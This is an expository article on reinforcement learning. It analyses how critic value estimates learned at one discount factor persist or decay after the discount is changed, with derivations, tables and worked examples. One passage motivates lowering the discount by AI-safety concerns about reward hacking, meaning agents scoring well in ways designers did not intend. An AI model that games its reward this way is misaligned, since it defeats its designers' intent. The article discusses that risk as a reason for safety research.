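# Changing the discount factor during training and what happens to values learned at the old one

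## Discount factors, value functions and critics

Reinforcement learning methods train a system, called the agent, to make a long sequence of decisions by trial and error. At every step the agent observes the state of its environment (such as the pixels of a video game or the joint angles of a robot), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, either directly or by assigning probabilities to the possible actions. Textbooks model this process as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

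A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, so somebody has to decide how much a late reward counts. The discount factor, γ, settles this. It is a number between 0 and 1, and it multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The discounted total from step *t* onwards is the return:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$$

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes two purposes of the discount factor γ. It keeps the return finite in tasks that never end, if γ < 1 and rewards are bounded. It also favours early rewards, which encourages the agent to reach its goal quickly. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. An agent with γ = 0 is called myopic because it considers only the immediate reward.

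For any γ between 0 and 1, the weight on a future reward never reaches zero, so there is no hard limit to how far ahead the agent's objective extends. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly the number of future steps that matter. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and about 333 at 0.997. The formula can also be read as the expected length of an interaction that has a probability of 1−γ of ending at each step, an interpretation Murphy gives. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, relate the effective horizon to a half-life, the number of steps after which a reward's discounted value has halved.

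| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Steps until a reward loses half its weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 0.37 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 0.74 |

Rewards beyond the horizon still count toward the value. At γ = 0.99, where the horizon is 100 steps, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight and later steps carry the other 37%. The horizon is also easy to misjudge from γ, because 0.99 and 0.997 look nearly the same but the horizon at 0.997 is more than three times as long.

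### Value functions and the Bellman equations

The value function of a policy π, in symbols V^π(s), is the expected return from state *s* when the agent follows π from there on. Its companion Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action *a* first and follows π afterwards. The recursion in the return carries over to these averages. For a fixed policy it gives the Bellman equation

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma V^{\pi}(s') \,\right]$$

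where *s'* is the next state and the average runs over the policy's actions and the environment's transitions. For the best possible policy, a maximum over the next action takes the place of the policy's own choice:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a') \,\right]$$

An agent with access to Q* behaves optimally by taking, in each state, the action with the highest Q*.

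Both equations define a value in terms of other values, but for any γ below 1 each has exactly one solution. One can find it by starting from any guess and repeatedly replacing each state's value with the right-hand side of the equation. Each such replacement, called a Bellman backup, is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two value functions closer by at least a fixed factor. Repeated backups therefore converge to the same solution from every starting point.

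In an example from Murphy, three states lie in a column with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, and the only reward is a 1 for leaving through the bottom exit. At γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the lowest state, 0.9 from the middle one and 0.81 from the top. At γ = 0, these values are 1, 0 and 0. At γ = 1, moving down is worth 1 from every state, but moving up from the middle state is also worth 1 because the agent can turn round later, so the values don't favour the shorter route.

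### How an agent learns values from experience

Computing exact backups requires the environment's transition probabilities, and an agent rarely has those. It has to estimate values from what happens to it. Monte Carlo estimation does so by waiting for the end of an episode and averaging the returns, which is sound but slow and noisy. Temporal-difference learning updates after every step instead. When the agent moves from *s* to *s'* and receives reward *r*, it applies

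$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \eta \left[\, r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) \,\right]$$

where η is the learning rate, r + γV(s') is the target, and the bracket as a whole is the temporal-difference error. The target contains the agent's own estimate for the next state. This use of one estimate to train another is bootstrapping, and it means that an error in V(s') passes into V(s), shrunk by a factor of γ. Q-learning is the same idea for the best policy, with the highest Q-value in the next state taking the place of V(s').

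Murphy traces a run of the column example in which all the estimates begin at zero, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate is 1. In the first episode, the agent learns that moving down from the lowest state is worth 1. The middle state gets its value of 0.9 only in the second episode, and the top state gets 0.81 only in the third. Bootstrapping passes value back from the reward one step at a time, and it would pass an outdated value back along the same path.

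The agent need not bootstrap after a single step. An n-step return adds up *n* observed rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

$$G_{t:t+n} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^{n} V(s_{t+n})$$

A larger *n* makes the target depend more on observed rewards and less on the current value estimate. The λ-return averages the *n*-step returns over all *n*, with weights (1−λ)λ^{n−1}, so no single *n* has to be chosen. Setting λ = 0 gives the one-step target, and λ = 1 gives the Monte Carlo return.

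With a handful of states, the agent can keep its values in a table. For a video game it needs a neural network, which makes bootstrapping prone to instability because every update to the network also changes its training target. The deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games from screen images in 2015, made two techniques standard. The first is a target network, a delayed copy of the value network that supplies the bootstrapped part of the target. Its weights either stay frozen between occasional refreshes or follow the main network as a slow moving average. The second is a replay buffer, which stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state). Training draws random batches from the buffer, so that each transition is used in many updates and consecutive transitions do not dominate a batch.

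A transition in the buffer contains a raw reward and no discount, so old transitions remain good training data if a developer changes γ. However, the policy and the weights of the value network and its delayed copy still reflect what the agent learned with the old discount.

Many agents use an actor-critic method, which keeps the policy, called the actor, separate from the critic, which estimates the value function, usually by temporal-difference learning. Training raises the actor's probability of taking actions that turn out better than the critic's estimate and lowers it for actions that turn out worse. DQN has no separate actor. It takes the action with the highest Q-value, apart from some random exploration, so its behaviour changes as soon as the ranking of its Q-values does. In an actor-critic method, a change in the critic's values affects the actor only through further training.

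### A value function belongs to one discount

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the Bellman equation is V = 1 + γV, so V = 1/(1−γ). The value is 100 at γ = 0.99 and 10 at γ = 0.9.

If the discount is lowered to 0.9, a critic that had correctly learned the value of 100 is immediately too high by a factor of ten, even though the environment and policy are the same. Chen and colleagues point out that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can be worth more than 1/(1−γ) in any state. That limit is now 10, so 100 is no longer a possible value. The surplus of 90 is the old-horizon excess, the part of the current estimate that the critic learned at the old discount and that is absent from the correct value at the new one.

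The size of the first correction is easy to work out. Write γ for the old discount and γ' for the new one, and suppose the critic is exactly right for its policy at γ. Then V(s) equals the average of r + γV(s'), the rewards cancel, and the average temporal-difference error after the change is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma' V(s') \,\right] - V(s) = (\gamma' - \gamma)\, \mathbb{E}\left[ V(s') \right]$$

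With a constant reward of 1, this is (0.9 − 0.99) × 100, or −9. The correct value is 10, but the first target is 91 because bootstrapping adds nine tenths of the old estimate to the reward. If the next step ends the episode, V(s') is zero and the old value is correct at any discount, which is why the lowest state of Murphy's column kept its value of 1 throughout.

Wrong values don't always lead to wrong behaviour. If the discount in that column drops from 0.9 to 0.5, the correct values for moving down become 1, 0.5 and 0.25, but down is still the best move everywhere. The old values cause errors when the new discount changes which action is best. For example, an agent might have to choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 in ten steps. At γ = 0.99 the delayed reward is worth 1.81, so the agent should wait. At γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.70, so the agent should take the 1. An agent that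 still acts on the values learned at 0.99 will keep waiting.

### Why anyone changes the discount

In practice, researchers tune γ like other training settings. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts that γ should ideally be part of the task and fixed before training, but adds that with neural networks a discount below 1 generally gives more stable performance, even when the task itself has no discounting. According to *Observe and Look Further* (2018), most Atari agents of the time used 0.99, which had been the highest value that allowed stable learning on every game. An additional loss term let that project use 0.999, for a horizon of 1,000 steps.

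The choice of discount factor can greatly affect performance. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a grid search in which the IMPALA agent trained on Atari games at four fixed discounts. In tests starting from positions taken from human play, its median score was 144% at γ = 0.99, 212% at 0.995, 209% at 0.998 and 115% at 0.999, where 100% is human performance. A longer horizon helped up to a point and then hurt, probably because bootstrapping propagates errors more strongly when γ is close to 1, an effect described in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), where a network learns to adjust a genetic algorithm's settings as it runs, larger discounts made long-horizon planning easier but learning less stable.

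As *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) notes, a policy that is optimal at a small discount factor can perform very poorly when evaluated at a large one. One compromise is to start with a low discount factor and raise it during training. François-Lavet, Fonteneau and Ernst (2015) did this in *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* to make learning faster and more stable, and Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023) raised the discount factor from 0.97 to 0.997 in *Bigger, Better, Faster*.

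The case for lowering the discount factor comes from AI safety, where some researchers want agents to give less weight to distant reward because long plans leave more room for reward hacking, which is scoring well in ways the designer did not want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists a limited planning horizon as a possible remedy, with the caveat that a naive version might leave agents incapable of long-term planning. The method in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) optimizes each action for its own immediate reward, the equivalent of γ = 0, and adds an overseer's judgement of the action's future usefulness to that reward.

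Those proposals are for training at a short horizon from the start. To get the same result from an agent already trained at a long horizon, a developer could lower γ and continue training, but the critic would start with values like the 100 above, and those values would be used to compute the targets meant to correct them. After γ is lowered, do the old values disappear, how fast, and what can make them persist?

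## How repeated backups remove the old values

Repeated backups remove the old values in the simplest setting, where the environment has finitely many states, the critic stores a separate value for each state, and training replaces all the values at once with their exact Bellman backups. Each backup at the new discount factor γ' multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ', whatever values the critic started with.

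### Why each backup shrinks the error

For a fixed policy, let *r* be the list of expected immediate rewards, one per state. Let *P* be the table of transition probabilities, whose row for state *s* gives the chance of landing in each state next. Multiplying *P* by a value function *V* gives *PV*, the average value of the next state. One full backup at the new discount, in symbols *T*, is

$$TV = r + \gamma' P V$$

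Take any two value functions *V* and *W* and back up both. The rewards cancel on subtraction, which leaves TV − TW = γ'P(V − W). Each entry of P(V − W) is an average of gaps between *V* and *W*, and an average is never larger than its largest ingredient. Writing ‖·‖ for the largest absolute gap in any state,

$$\lVert TV - TW \rVert \le \gamma' \lVert V - W \rVert$$

This is the contraction property. It rules out two different solutions of the Bellman equation, because a backup would leave both unchanged, and the gap between them would have to be no larger than γ' times itself. The only solution is V_γ', the correct value function at the new discount. Now start from the old values, V₀ = V_γ, and compare each backup with V_γ', which backups leave alone. After *k* backups,

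$$\lVert V_k - V_{\gamma'} \rVert \le (\gamma')^k\, \lVert V_{\gamma} - V_{\gamma'} \rVert$$

The old discount affects the size of the initial error on the right and has no influence on the rate.

Chen and colleagues prove the same inequality for the backup that takes the best next action. Their proof also uses the fact that the maxima of two lists differ by no more than the largest difference between corresponding entries. The result therefore covers a Q-learning critic as well as one that evaluates a fixed policy. They use the inequality to show that bringing the error below ε takes at most 1/(1−γ') × log(initial error/ε) backups, regardless of the number of states. Their bound also holds for policy iteration, which solves for the current policy's values exactly, switches to the best actions under those values, and repeats. If a developer lowers γ and runs policy iteration, only the old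 policy carries over, because the old values never enter a target.

In an actor-critic agent, the policy changes while the critic learns, so the correct values change too. A weaker form of the argument still holds. Suppose one critic starts from the old values and another from zeros, and both are backed up under the same sequence of policies. They share the same *r* and *P* at every backup, so each backup multiplies the gap between them by at most γ'. But an actor that trained on the old values may go through a different sequence of policies than a fresh actor would, and the contraction of the critic's values doesn't limit that difference.

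If no reward is negative, the estimates also come down without rising or overshooting in any state. The old values V₀ = V_γ satisfy V_γ = r + γPV_γ, so the first backup lowers them by (γ−γ')PV_γ, which is never negative. Hence V₁ ≤ V₀ in every state. Backups preserve this ordering because *P* has no negative entries, so backing up both sides gives V₂ ≤ V₁, and so on. A higher discount factor cannot lower values when rewards are non-negative, so V₀ ≥ V_γ'. By the same argument, every later estimate stays at or above V_γ'.

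With a reward of −1 at every step, the direction reverses and the estimate rises from −100 to −10. When rewards have mixed signs, the error in a single state can grow for a while or change sign, because the contraction limits only the largest error over all the states.

### The size of the initial excess

The old-horizon excess at the start is D = V_γ − V_γ'. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

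$$D = \gamma P V_{\gamma} - \gamma' P V_{\gamma'} = (\gamma - \gamma')\, P V_{\gamma} + \gamma' P D$$

and solving for *D* gives

$$D = (\gamma - \gamma')\,(I - \gamma' P)^{-1} P V_{\gamma}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse is shorthand for the sum I + γ'P + γ'²P² + ⋯, which collects the discounted contributions of all later steps.

The equation for *D* has the same form as a Bellman equation, so the excess is itself a value function at the new discount, for an imaginary reward equal to (γ−γ') times the average old value of the next state. If the real reward is 1 per step and the discount is cut from 0.99 to 0.9, the imaginary reward is 9 per step, which is also the size of the first temporal-difference error after the change. Discounted at 0.9, this reward gives an excess of 90.

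If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then V_γ is at most R_max/(1−γ), and the weights in the sum add up to 1/(1−γ'). This gives the bound

$$\lVert V_{\gamma} - V_{\gamma'} \rVert \le \frac{(\gamma - \gamma')\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}$$

which appears as a lemma, valid for any fixed policy, in *On the Value of Myopic Behavior in Policy Reuse* (2023). The fraction looks complicated, but it is just the difference between the two effective horizons, 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ'), multiplied by R_max. For the cut from 0.99 to 0.9 it is 100 − 10 = 90 per unit of reward. A constant reward reaches the bound exactly, so no tighter one can hold in general.

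The bound also applies to the optimal values, even though the optimal policy may change with the discount. If π is the optimal policy at the old discount, the optimal value at the new discount is at least π's value there. The optimal value therefore falls by no more than π's value does.

The excess can also be written with the two discounts swapped, as D = (γ−γ')(I−γP)⁻¹PV_γ'. The imaginary reward then comes from the correct new values and is discounted at the old factor. In the example, this reward is 0.09 × 10 = 0.9 per step, which adds up to 90 when discounted at 0.99. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) quotes this version, written as an infinite series, from a 2016 paper by Jiang, Singh and Tewari. *Separating value functions across time-scales* (Romoff, Henderson and colleagues, 2019) derives it as a Bellman-type equation so that a critic can learn the difference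 as a separate component.

Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) also prove this in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, and they use the same algebra to expand the values at a high discount factor as a series whose first term is the value function at a low one. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 with a reward of 1 per step, the terms are 10, 9, 8.1 and so on, each 0.9 times the one before, and they sum to 100. In general, each term is at most (γ_high − γ_low)/(1 − γ_low) times the size of the one before. In a test on a random ten-state environment, with discount factors of 0.2 and 0.8, the error of the exact series fell exponentially as they added terms. When they estimated the terms from ten sampled trajectories, the error fell at first and then rose slowly.

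Running this expansion backwards after lowering the discount usually fails because the sum diverges. For example, going from a value of 100 to one of 10 gives the terms 100, −900, 8,100 and so on. With a constant reward, the backward series converges only if the new horizon is more than half the old one, so from 0.99 the new discount must be above 0.98. Repeated backups converge however far the discount fell, because each one multiplies the remaining error by γ'P.

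### Two examples

In the constant-reward example, the estimate falls from 100 toward 10, reaching 41.4 after ten backups and 20.9 after twenty. The excess over 10 after *k* backups is exactly 90 × 0.9^k, so the general bound is an equality here. The excess halves about every 6.6 backups and falls below 1 at the 43rd, close to the limit of 45 given by Chen and colleagues' formula.

A deeper cut leaves a slightly larger excess to remove, but removes it much sooner:

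| New discount (old discount 0.99) | Correct value | Initial excess | Backups until the excess is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 80 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 | 43 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 98 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 1 |

At γ' = 0 the target contains no bootstrapped value, so one backup replaces everything the critic learned at the old discount.

The second example is about behaviour. An agent chooses once between action A, which pays 1 immediately and ends the episode, and action B, which leads down a corridor and pays 10 after 20 steps. At a discount of 0.99, B is worth 8.18 and the agent should take it. A developer then lowers the discount to 0.8, where B is worth only 0.115 and A is much better. Q(A) is 1 throughout. Q(B) comes down as follows:

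| Backups at 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q(B) | 8.18 | 2.82 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.115 |

After *k* backups, the estimate discounts *k* of the 20 steps at 0.8 and the other 20 − k at 0.99. An agent that picks the action with the highest Q-value keeps choosing B through the first nine backups and switches to A at the tenth, when Q(B) is still more than eight times its final value. Q(B) becomes exactly right at the twentieth backup, because its target then depends on the real reward at the end of the corridor rather than on an old estimate.

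An agent can choose optimal actions well before its value estimates are correct. Lee (2026), in *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point*, proves a general version of this for Q-value iteration, which repeatedly backs up a whole table of Q-values using the best next action. The result depends on the smallest gap, over all states, between the correct value of the best action and that of the best inferior action. Once every estimate is within less than half that gap of its correct value, the agent's choices are optimal, and further backups keep them optimal. Adding the same constant to every estimate doesn't change the agent's choices, so the distance from the correct values can be measured after subtracting whichever constant makes it smallest.

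In the example, the difference is 0.885, and half of it is 0.442. After ten backups the errors range from 0 to 0.856, so subtracting the midpoint leaves errors of at most 0.428 in size. This is below 0.442, so the condition holds after ten backups, though it does not hold after nine.

The agent switches to the new action sooner when that action is better by a wider margin under the new discount factor. If B's reward were 80 instead of 10, its correct value at 0.8 would be 0.92, just below A's 1, and the agent would keep choosing B until the twentieth backup.

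### The part that lasts longest

After *k* backups under a fixed policy, the excess in a state equals (γ')^k times the average initial excess in the states the agent will occupy *k* steps later. If the excess is high in some states and low in others, averaging over a few steps of movement cancels the differences. Averaging does not reduce an excess that all states share, so only the discount shrinks it.

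An eigenvector of *P* is a pattern of values across the states that keeps its shape when one replaces each state's value with the average value of the next state. The replacement only multiplies the pattern by a factor μ, the eigenvalue. μ is 1 for a pattern with the same value everywhere, near 1 for one that changes slowly along the agent's path, and near zero or negative for one that changes a lot from step to step.

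When *P* is diagonalizable, any value function is a sum of such patterns, and a backup at γ' multiplies the error in each pattern by γ'μ. A reward component of size 1 in a given pattern contributes 1/(1−γμ) to the value at discount γ, so the initial excess in that pattern is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma\mu} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma'\mu} = \frac{(\gamma-\gamma')\,\mu}{(1-\gamma\mu)(1-\gamma'\mu)}$$

For the cut from 0.99 to 0.9:

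| μ | Initial excess per unit of reward | Factor per backup | Excess after ten backups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 0.9 | 31.4 |
| 0.99 | 41.1 | 0.891 | 13.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 0.81 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.00006 |

The patterns that disappear most slowly also contain nearly all of the excess. The excess makes up 90% of the old value at μ = 1 and about 8% at μ = 0.5.

In an environment with two rooms, the agent receives 1 per step in the left room and nothing in the right, and it switches rooms with probability 0.05 at each step. The transition matrix has eigenvalue 1 for the average value of the two rooms and 0.9 for the difference between them. The rooms are worth 54.6 and 45.4 at a discount factor of 0.99, and 7.6 and 2.4 at a discount factor of 0.9. After ten backups at the new discount factor of 0.9, starting from the old values, the estimated difference is 5.7, within 10% of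 the correct 5.3, but the estimated average is 20.7 instead of 5.

Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, find the same ordering for temporal-difference learning with a table of values and small steps. The error in a pattern with eigenvalue μ decays as exp(−t(1−γμ)), where *t* is the amount of training. They checked this on MountainCar, a test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Under temporal-difference updates, the 25 smoothest patterns converged more slowly than 25 patterns with negative eigenvalues. The value function of a near-optimal MountainCar policy consisted mostly of smooth patterns, though it needed others to fit a sharp edge. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) reports more weight on smooth patterns in most of the environments it examines, so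 value functions probably often have a large component that converges slowly.

The slow component is also hard to see in the training loss. Lyle and colleagues show that each pattern of error is multiplied by (1−γμ) in the temporal-difference error. At γ' = 0.9, a uniform excess of 10 produces an average temporal-difference error of only 1, while an error of the same size at μ = 0.5 produces one of 5.5. In the worst case, the true error is 1/(1−γ') times the temporal-difference error, the same amplification factor that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives for mistakes in the reward. A developer who sees the loss settle after lowering γ could easily conclude that the excess is gone when much of it remains.

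Whether a uniform excess does harm depends on how the values are used. Lee (2026), in *Switching-Geometry Analysis of Deflated Q-Value Iteration*, notes that adding the same constant to every Q-value doesn't change the ranking of actions, and that each backup multiplies the constant by the discount factor. Lee analyses a correction that takes the average change produced by a backup, multiplies it by γ'/(1−γ'), and adds the result to every entry. In the constant-reward example, the first backup changes the estimate by −9 and the multiplier is 9, so the corrected estimate is 91 − 81 = 10, which is the correct value. The correction speeds up only the convergence of the values, since Lee proves that the sequence of preferred actions is the same with and without it.

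This relies on the excess being the same for every action, which fails when an action ends the episode, because no later value enters that action's target. Suppose the agent in the constant-reward example can also leave at any time for a one-off payment of 15. At 0.99 it should stay, since staying is worth 100. At 0.9 it should leave, since staying one more step and then leaving is worth 1 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.5. But the estimate for staying is still 15.2 after 27 backups, so the agent doesn't leave until the 28th. Only the estimate for staying has an excess, so the excess distorts the choice even though the reward is constant over time.

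Differences between states generally settle at least as fast as the level does. *Revisiting Value Iteration* (2025) measures error by the spread between its highest and lowest entries and finds that this spread shrinks by the usual power of the discount times a further factor. *Beyond the Bellman Fixed Point* identifies the two cases where Lee's faster rate is unavailable. In the first, some policy traps the agent in one of several regions. Each region then has its own constant level, and the gap between the levels, which may determine the best region to enter, shrinks only by a factor of γ' per backup. In the second, a policy sends the agent round a strict cycle, so the states never mix.

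The eigenvalue analysis does not cover the corridor in the second example, because the corridor's transition matrix is not diagonalizable. The excess moves back along the corridor one step per backup and leaves Q(B) only at the twentieth, even though all the eigenvalues except the end state's are zero. Eigenvalues describe long-run behavior, and in an environment made of long one-way paths, the delay before that behavior begins can take up most of the time needed to remove the old values.

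### Targets that look further ahead

A one-step target weights the old estimate by γ', and an n-step target weights it by (γ')^n. Daley, White and Machado (2024), in *Averaging n-step Returns Reduces Variance in Reinforcement Learning*, give (γ')^n as the corresponding contraction factor. For any weighted average of n-step returns, the factor is the same weighted average of the powers. With the weights of the λ-return this comes to

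$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1} (\gamma')^n = \frac{\gamma'(1-\lambda)}{1-\lambda\gamma'}$$

Romoff and colleagues prove the same coefficient in a different way. At γ' = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the coefficient is 0.31, about the same as for an 11-step return. The excess of 90 falls below 1 after four backups, compared with five for a 10-step return and 43 for a one-step target.

Multi-step backups remove the old values in fewer backups, but each backup needs more data. For a fixed policy, an exact 10-step backup has the same effect as ten one-step backups in a row. At λ = 1 the target doesn't bootstrap, so fully replacing the old value with the average of the observed returns removes the whole excess in one backup at any γ'.

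With partial updates, one-step targets also remove a uniform excess much more slowly than full returns do. At a learning rate of 0.1, an update towards the expected full return removes a tenth of the error, whatever the pattern of errors across states. A one-step update at γ' = 0.9 removes a tenth of the temporal-difference error, which for a uniform excess is only a hundredth of the excess. Reducing an excess of 90 to 1 therefore takes 448 one-step updates of every state, compared with 43 using full returns.

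Long targets are noisier because they add up more random rewards and transitions. Daley and colleagues model this noise by assuming that all temporal-difference errors have the same variance and that every pair is equally correlated. If the errors are uncorrelated, the variance of an n-step return is proportional to the sum of the first *n* terms of 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + ⋯. This sum stays below 5.3 at a discount of 0.9, however long the return, but can reach 50 at 0.99. Lowering the discount may therefore make long targets usable that were too noisy before. Daley and colleagues also prove that a λ-return is less noisy than an n-step return with the same contraction factor, unless the errors are perfectly correlated.

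Long multistep targets have another weakness when their rewards come from a replay buffer. Some of those rewards followed actions chosen by an earlier policy, perhaps while the discount factor was still high. Daley and colleagues note that this biases the targets unless one corrects for the difference in policies, and that deep reinforcement learning methods commonly skip the correction. Longer targets remove the old value estimate faster, but their rewards can still reflect the old policy's behaviour.

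### Raising the discount is slower

The contraction argument works for a change in either direction, but the new discount factor always sets the rate. If a developer raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in the constant-reward example, the estimate starts at 10 and the correct value is 100. The initial error is 90, as before, but each backup removes only 1% of the remaining error. Getting within 1 of the correct value takes 448 backups, compared with 43 for the cut from 0.99 to 0.9. Part of that gap comes from using the same absolute tolerance for a much larger value. Getting within 10% of the correct value takes 219 backups after the increase and 43 after the cut.

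*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that the number of backups needed to reach a fixed tolerance grows slightly faster than the effective horizon, because the values grow along with the horizon. Longer targets also help less at a discount factor of 0.99 than at 0.9. With λ = 0.95, the contraction factor at 0.99 is 0.83, and the same error of 90 needs 25 backups to fall below 1, compared with four at 0.9.

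### Conditions for the result

The proof treats training as a sequence of complete, exact backups, and real training departs from that in several ways. For the old values to disappear at the rate above, four things have to hold:

- Training updates every state and action. The contraction limits the largest error anywhere in the table, and an entry that training never touches keeps its old value and can pass it on to other entries through bootstrapping.
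- The updates come often enough. A rate of γ' per backup is little use if training stops after ten backups, and small learning rates or rare visits to a state can stretch one backup's worth of progress over many updates.
- The targets are fresh. Each factor of γ' requires a target that already includes the previous backup's improvement. If a target network stays frozen at the old values for 10,000 updates, all 10,000 together achieve at most what one full backup would.
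- The critic can represent each value independently. In a table, correcting one entry leaves the others alone. A neural network shares its weights across states, so an update that lowers the value of one state can raise the value of another.

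## What incomplete updating leaves behind

Complete backups at the new discount factor γ' eventually remove all of the old-horizon excess, but real training takes small steps, refreshes its targets only occasionally, skips some states, and sometimes reuses numbers computed at the old discount. Any of these can slow or stop this removal, even when the critic stores a separate entry for every state.

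### Small steps and shrinking learning rates

With one-step targets and a learning rate of η, updating every state once multiplies a uniform excess by 1 − η(1−γ'). At η = 0.1 and γ' = 0.9 this factor is 0.99, so the constant-reward example needs 448 such updates instead of 43 complete backups.

A small fixed learning rate only causes delay, but one that shrinks towards zero can make the excess permanent. After a series of updates, the fraction of the excess that remains is approximately

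$$\exp\left[-(1-\gamma')(\eta_1 + \eta_2 + \eta_3 + \cdots)\right]$$

so the outcome depends on the sum of the learning rates still to come. At γ' = 0.9, reducing an excess of 90 to 1 takes a sum of 45. If η starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 1% per update, all future learning rates add up to only 10. The estimate then settles near 43 instead of 10, however long training continues.

Many runs lower the learning rate in a straight line to zero. Suppose a run updates every state 1,000 times while η falls from 0.1 to zero, and the critic already has the value of 100 when the developer cuts the discount from 0.99 to 0.9. The excess at the end depends on the timing of the cut:

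| When the discount falls | Sum of remaining learning rates | Excess at the end |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 0.6 |
| Halfway through | 12.5 | 26 |
| Three quarters through | 3.1 | 66 |

A learning-rate schedule that guarantees convergence can still be too slow to be useful. With η = 1/t, counting *t* from the cut, the learning rates have an infinite sum, so the excess goes to zero. But it shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), and getting from 90 to 1 takes about 2 × 10^19 updates of every state.

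*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi et al., 2022) mentions decayed learning rates and decayed exploration as possible reasons an agent fails to adapt to a changed task, and suggests that retuning might fix this. A developer who lowers the discount factor late in a run should probably also restart the learning-rate schedule.

### Counting target refreshes

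A target network limits progress in a different way. *Target-Based Temporal Difference Learning* (2019) treats training with a periodically refreshed target as a series of problems, one for each frozen copy of the critic. In *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026), Weissmann, Aach and colleagues prove that, for a table of Q-values, the expected error after each refresh is at most the discount factor times the previous error, plus a term for how far the gradient steps fell short of an exact backup. Taking more gradient steps between refreshes can reduce only that added term.

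For a uniform excess, *K* updates per refresh multiply the excess by γ' + (1−γ')(1−η)^K. With η = 0.1, γ' = 0.9 and a starting excess of 90:

| Updates per refresh | Refreshes until the excess is below 1 | Total updates of every state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 448 | 448 |
| 10 | 67 | 670 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,300 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 430,000 |

If the target network is refreshed every 10,000 updates, only the first hundred or so updates after each refresh reduce the excess. A target network that follows the critic as a slow moving average also limits how fast the excess shrinks. If the average moves 0.5% of the way to the critic per update, the excess shrinks by at most about 0.05% per update and needs around 9,000 updates to fall from 90 to 1.

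Long intervals between refreshes help when rewards and transitions are random, because the extra updates average out the noise. Weissmann and colleagues show that the best interval grows geometrically during training, in proportion to γ^(−2n/3) after *n* refreshes. Early on, the contraction improves the estimates even when each backup is rough, but later progress needs more accurate backups. By the time the contraction has cut the error 90-fold, the interval has grown about 20-fold. If a developer then lowers the discount factor, the error jumps back up while the interval is at its longest, so by the same reasoning the interval should become short again.

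### States that training misses

In the corridor example, A gives a reward of 1 immediately, B gives a reward of 10 after 20 steps, and the discount factor has dropped from 0.99 to 0.8. Suppose training never updates the value of the corridor's fifth state, perhaps because the developer cuts every training episode short there and uses the critic's estimate in place of the remaining rewards.

The fifth state keeps its old value of 10 × 0.99^15 = 8.60. The states before it adjust to that value, and Q(B) converges to 0.8^5 × 8.60 = 2.82. B's value therefore stays above A's no matter how many updates the other states receive. In general, freezing the *k*-th state holds Q(B) at the level it would reach after *k* complete backups. Freezing any one of the first nine states keeps the agent choosing B, since even the ninth leaves Q(B) at 1.20. Freezing the tenth leaves it at 0.97, just below A's value.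 At γ' = 0, a frozen later state has no effect.

For a fixed policy, the permanent excess in any state *s* that training does update is

$$D(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[ (\gamma')^{\tau} D(s_\tau) \right]$$

where τ is the number of steps until the agent first enters a frozen state, and paths that never enter one contribute zero. Even a small gap in coverage can matter. In the constant-reward example, if each step has a 1% chance of leading to a state frozen at an excess of 90, the values elsewhere settle at 17.4 instead of 10.

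The agent's own choices can also stop the updates. Suppose the agent always takes the action with the higher estimate, uses a learning rate of 1, and updates each corridor state as it passes through. Each walk down the corridor then amounts to one backup. After ten walks Q(B) has fallen to 0.97, so the agent switches to A and stops updating the corridor. Q(B) stays at 0.97 instead of falling to 0.115, and the fifth state's value stays at 1.02 instead of falling to 0.35. At a discount of 0.8 this does no harm, because A is the right choice.

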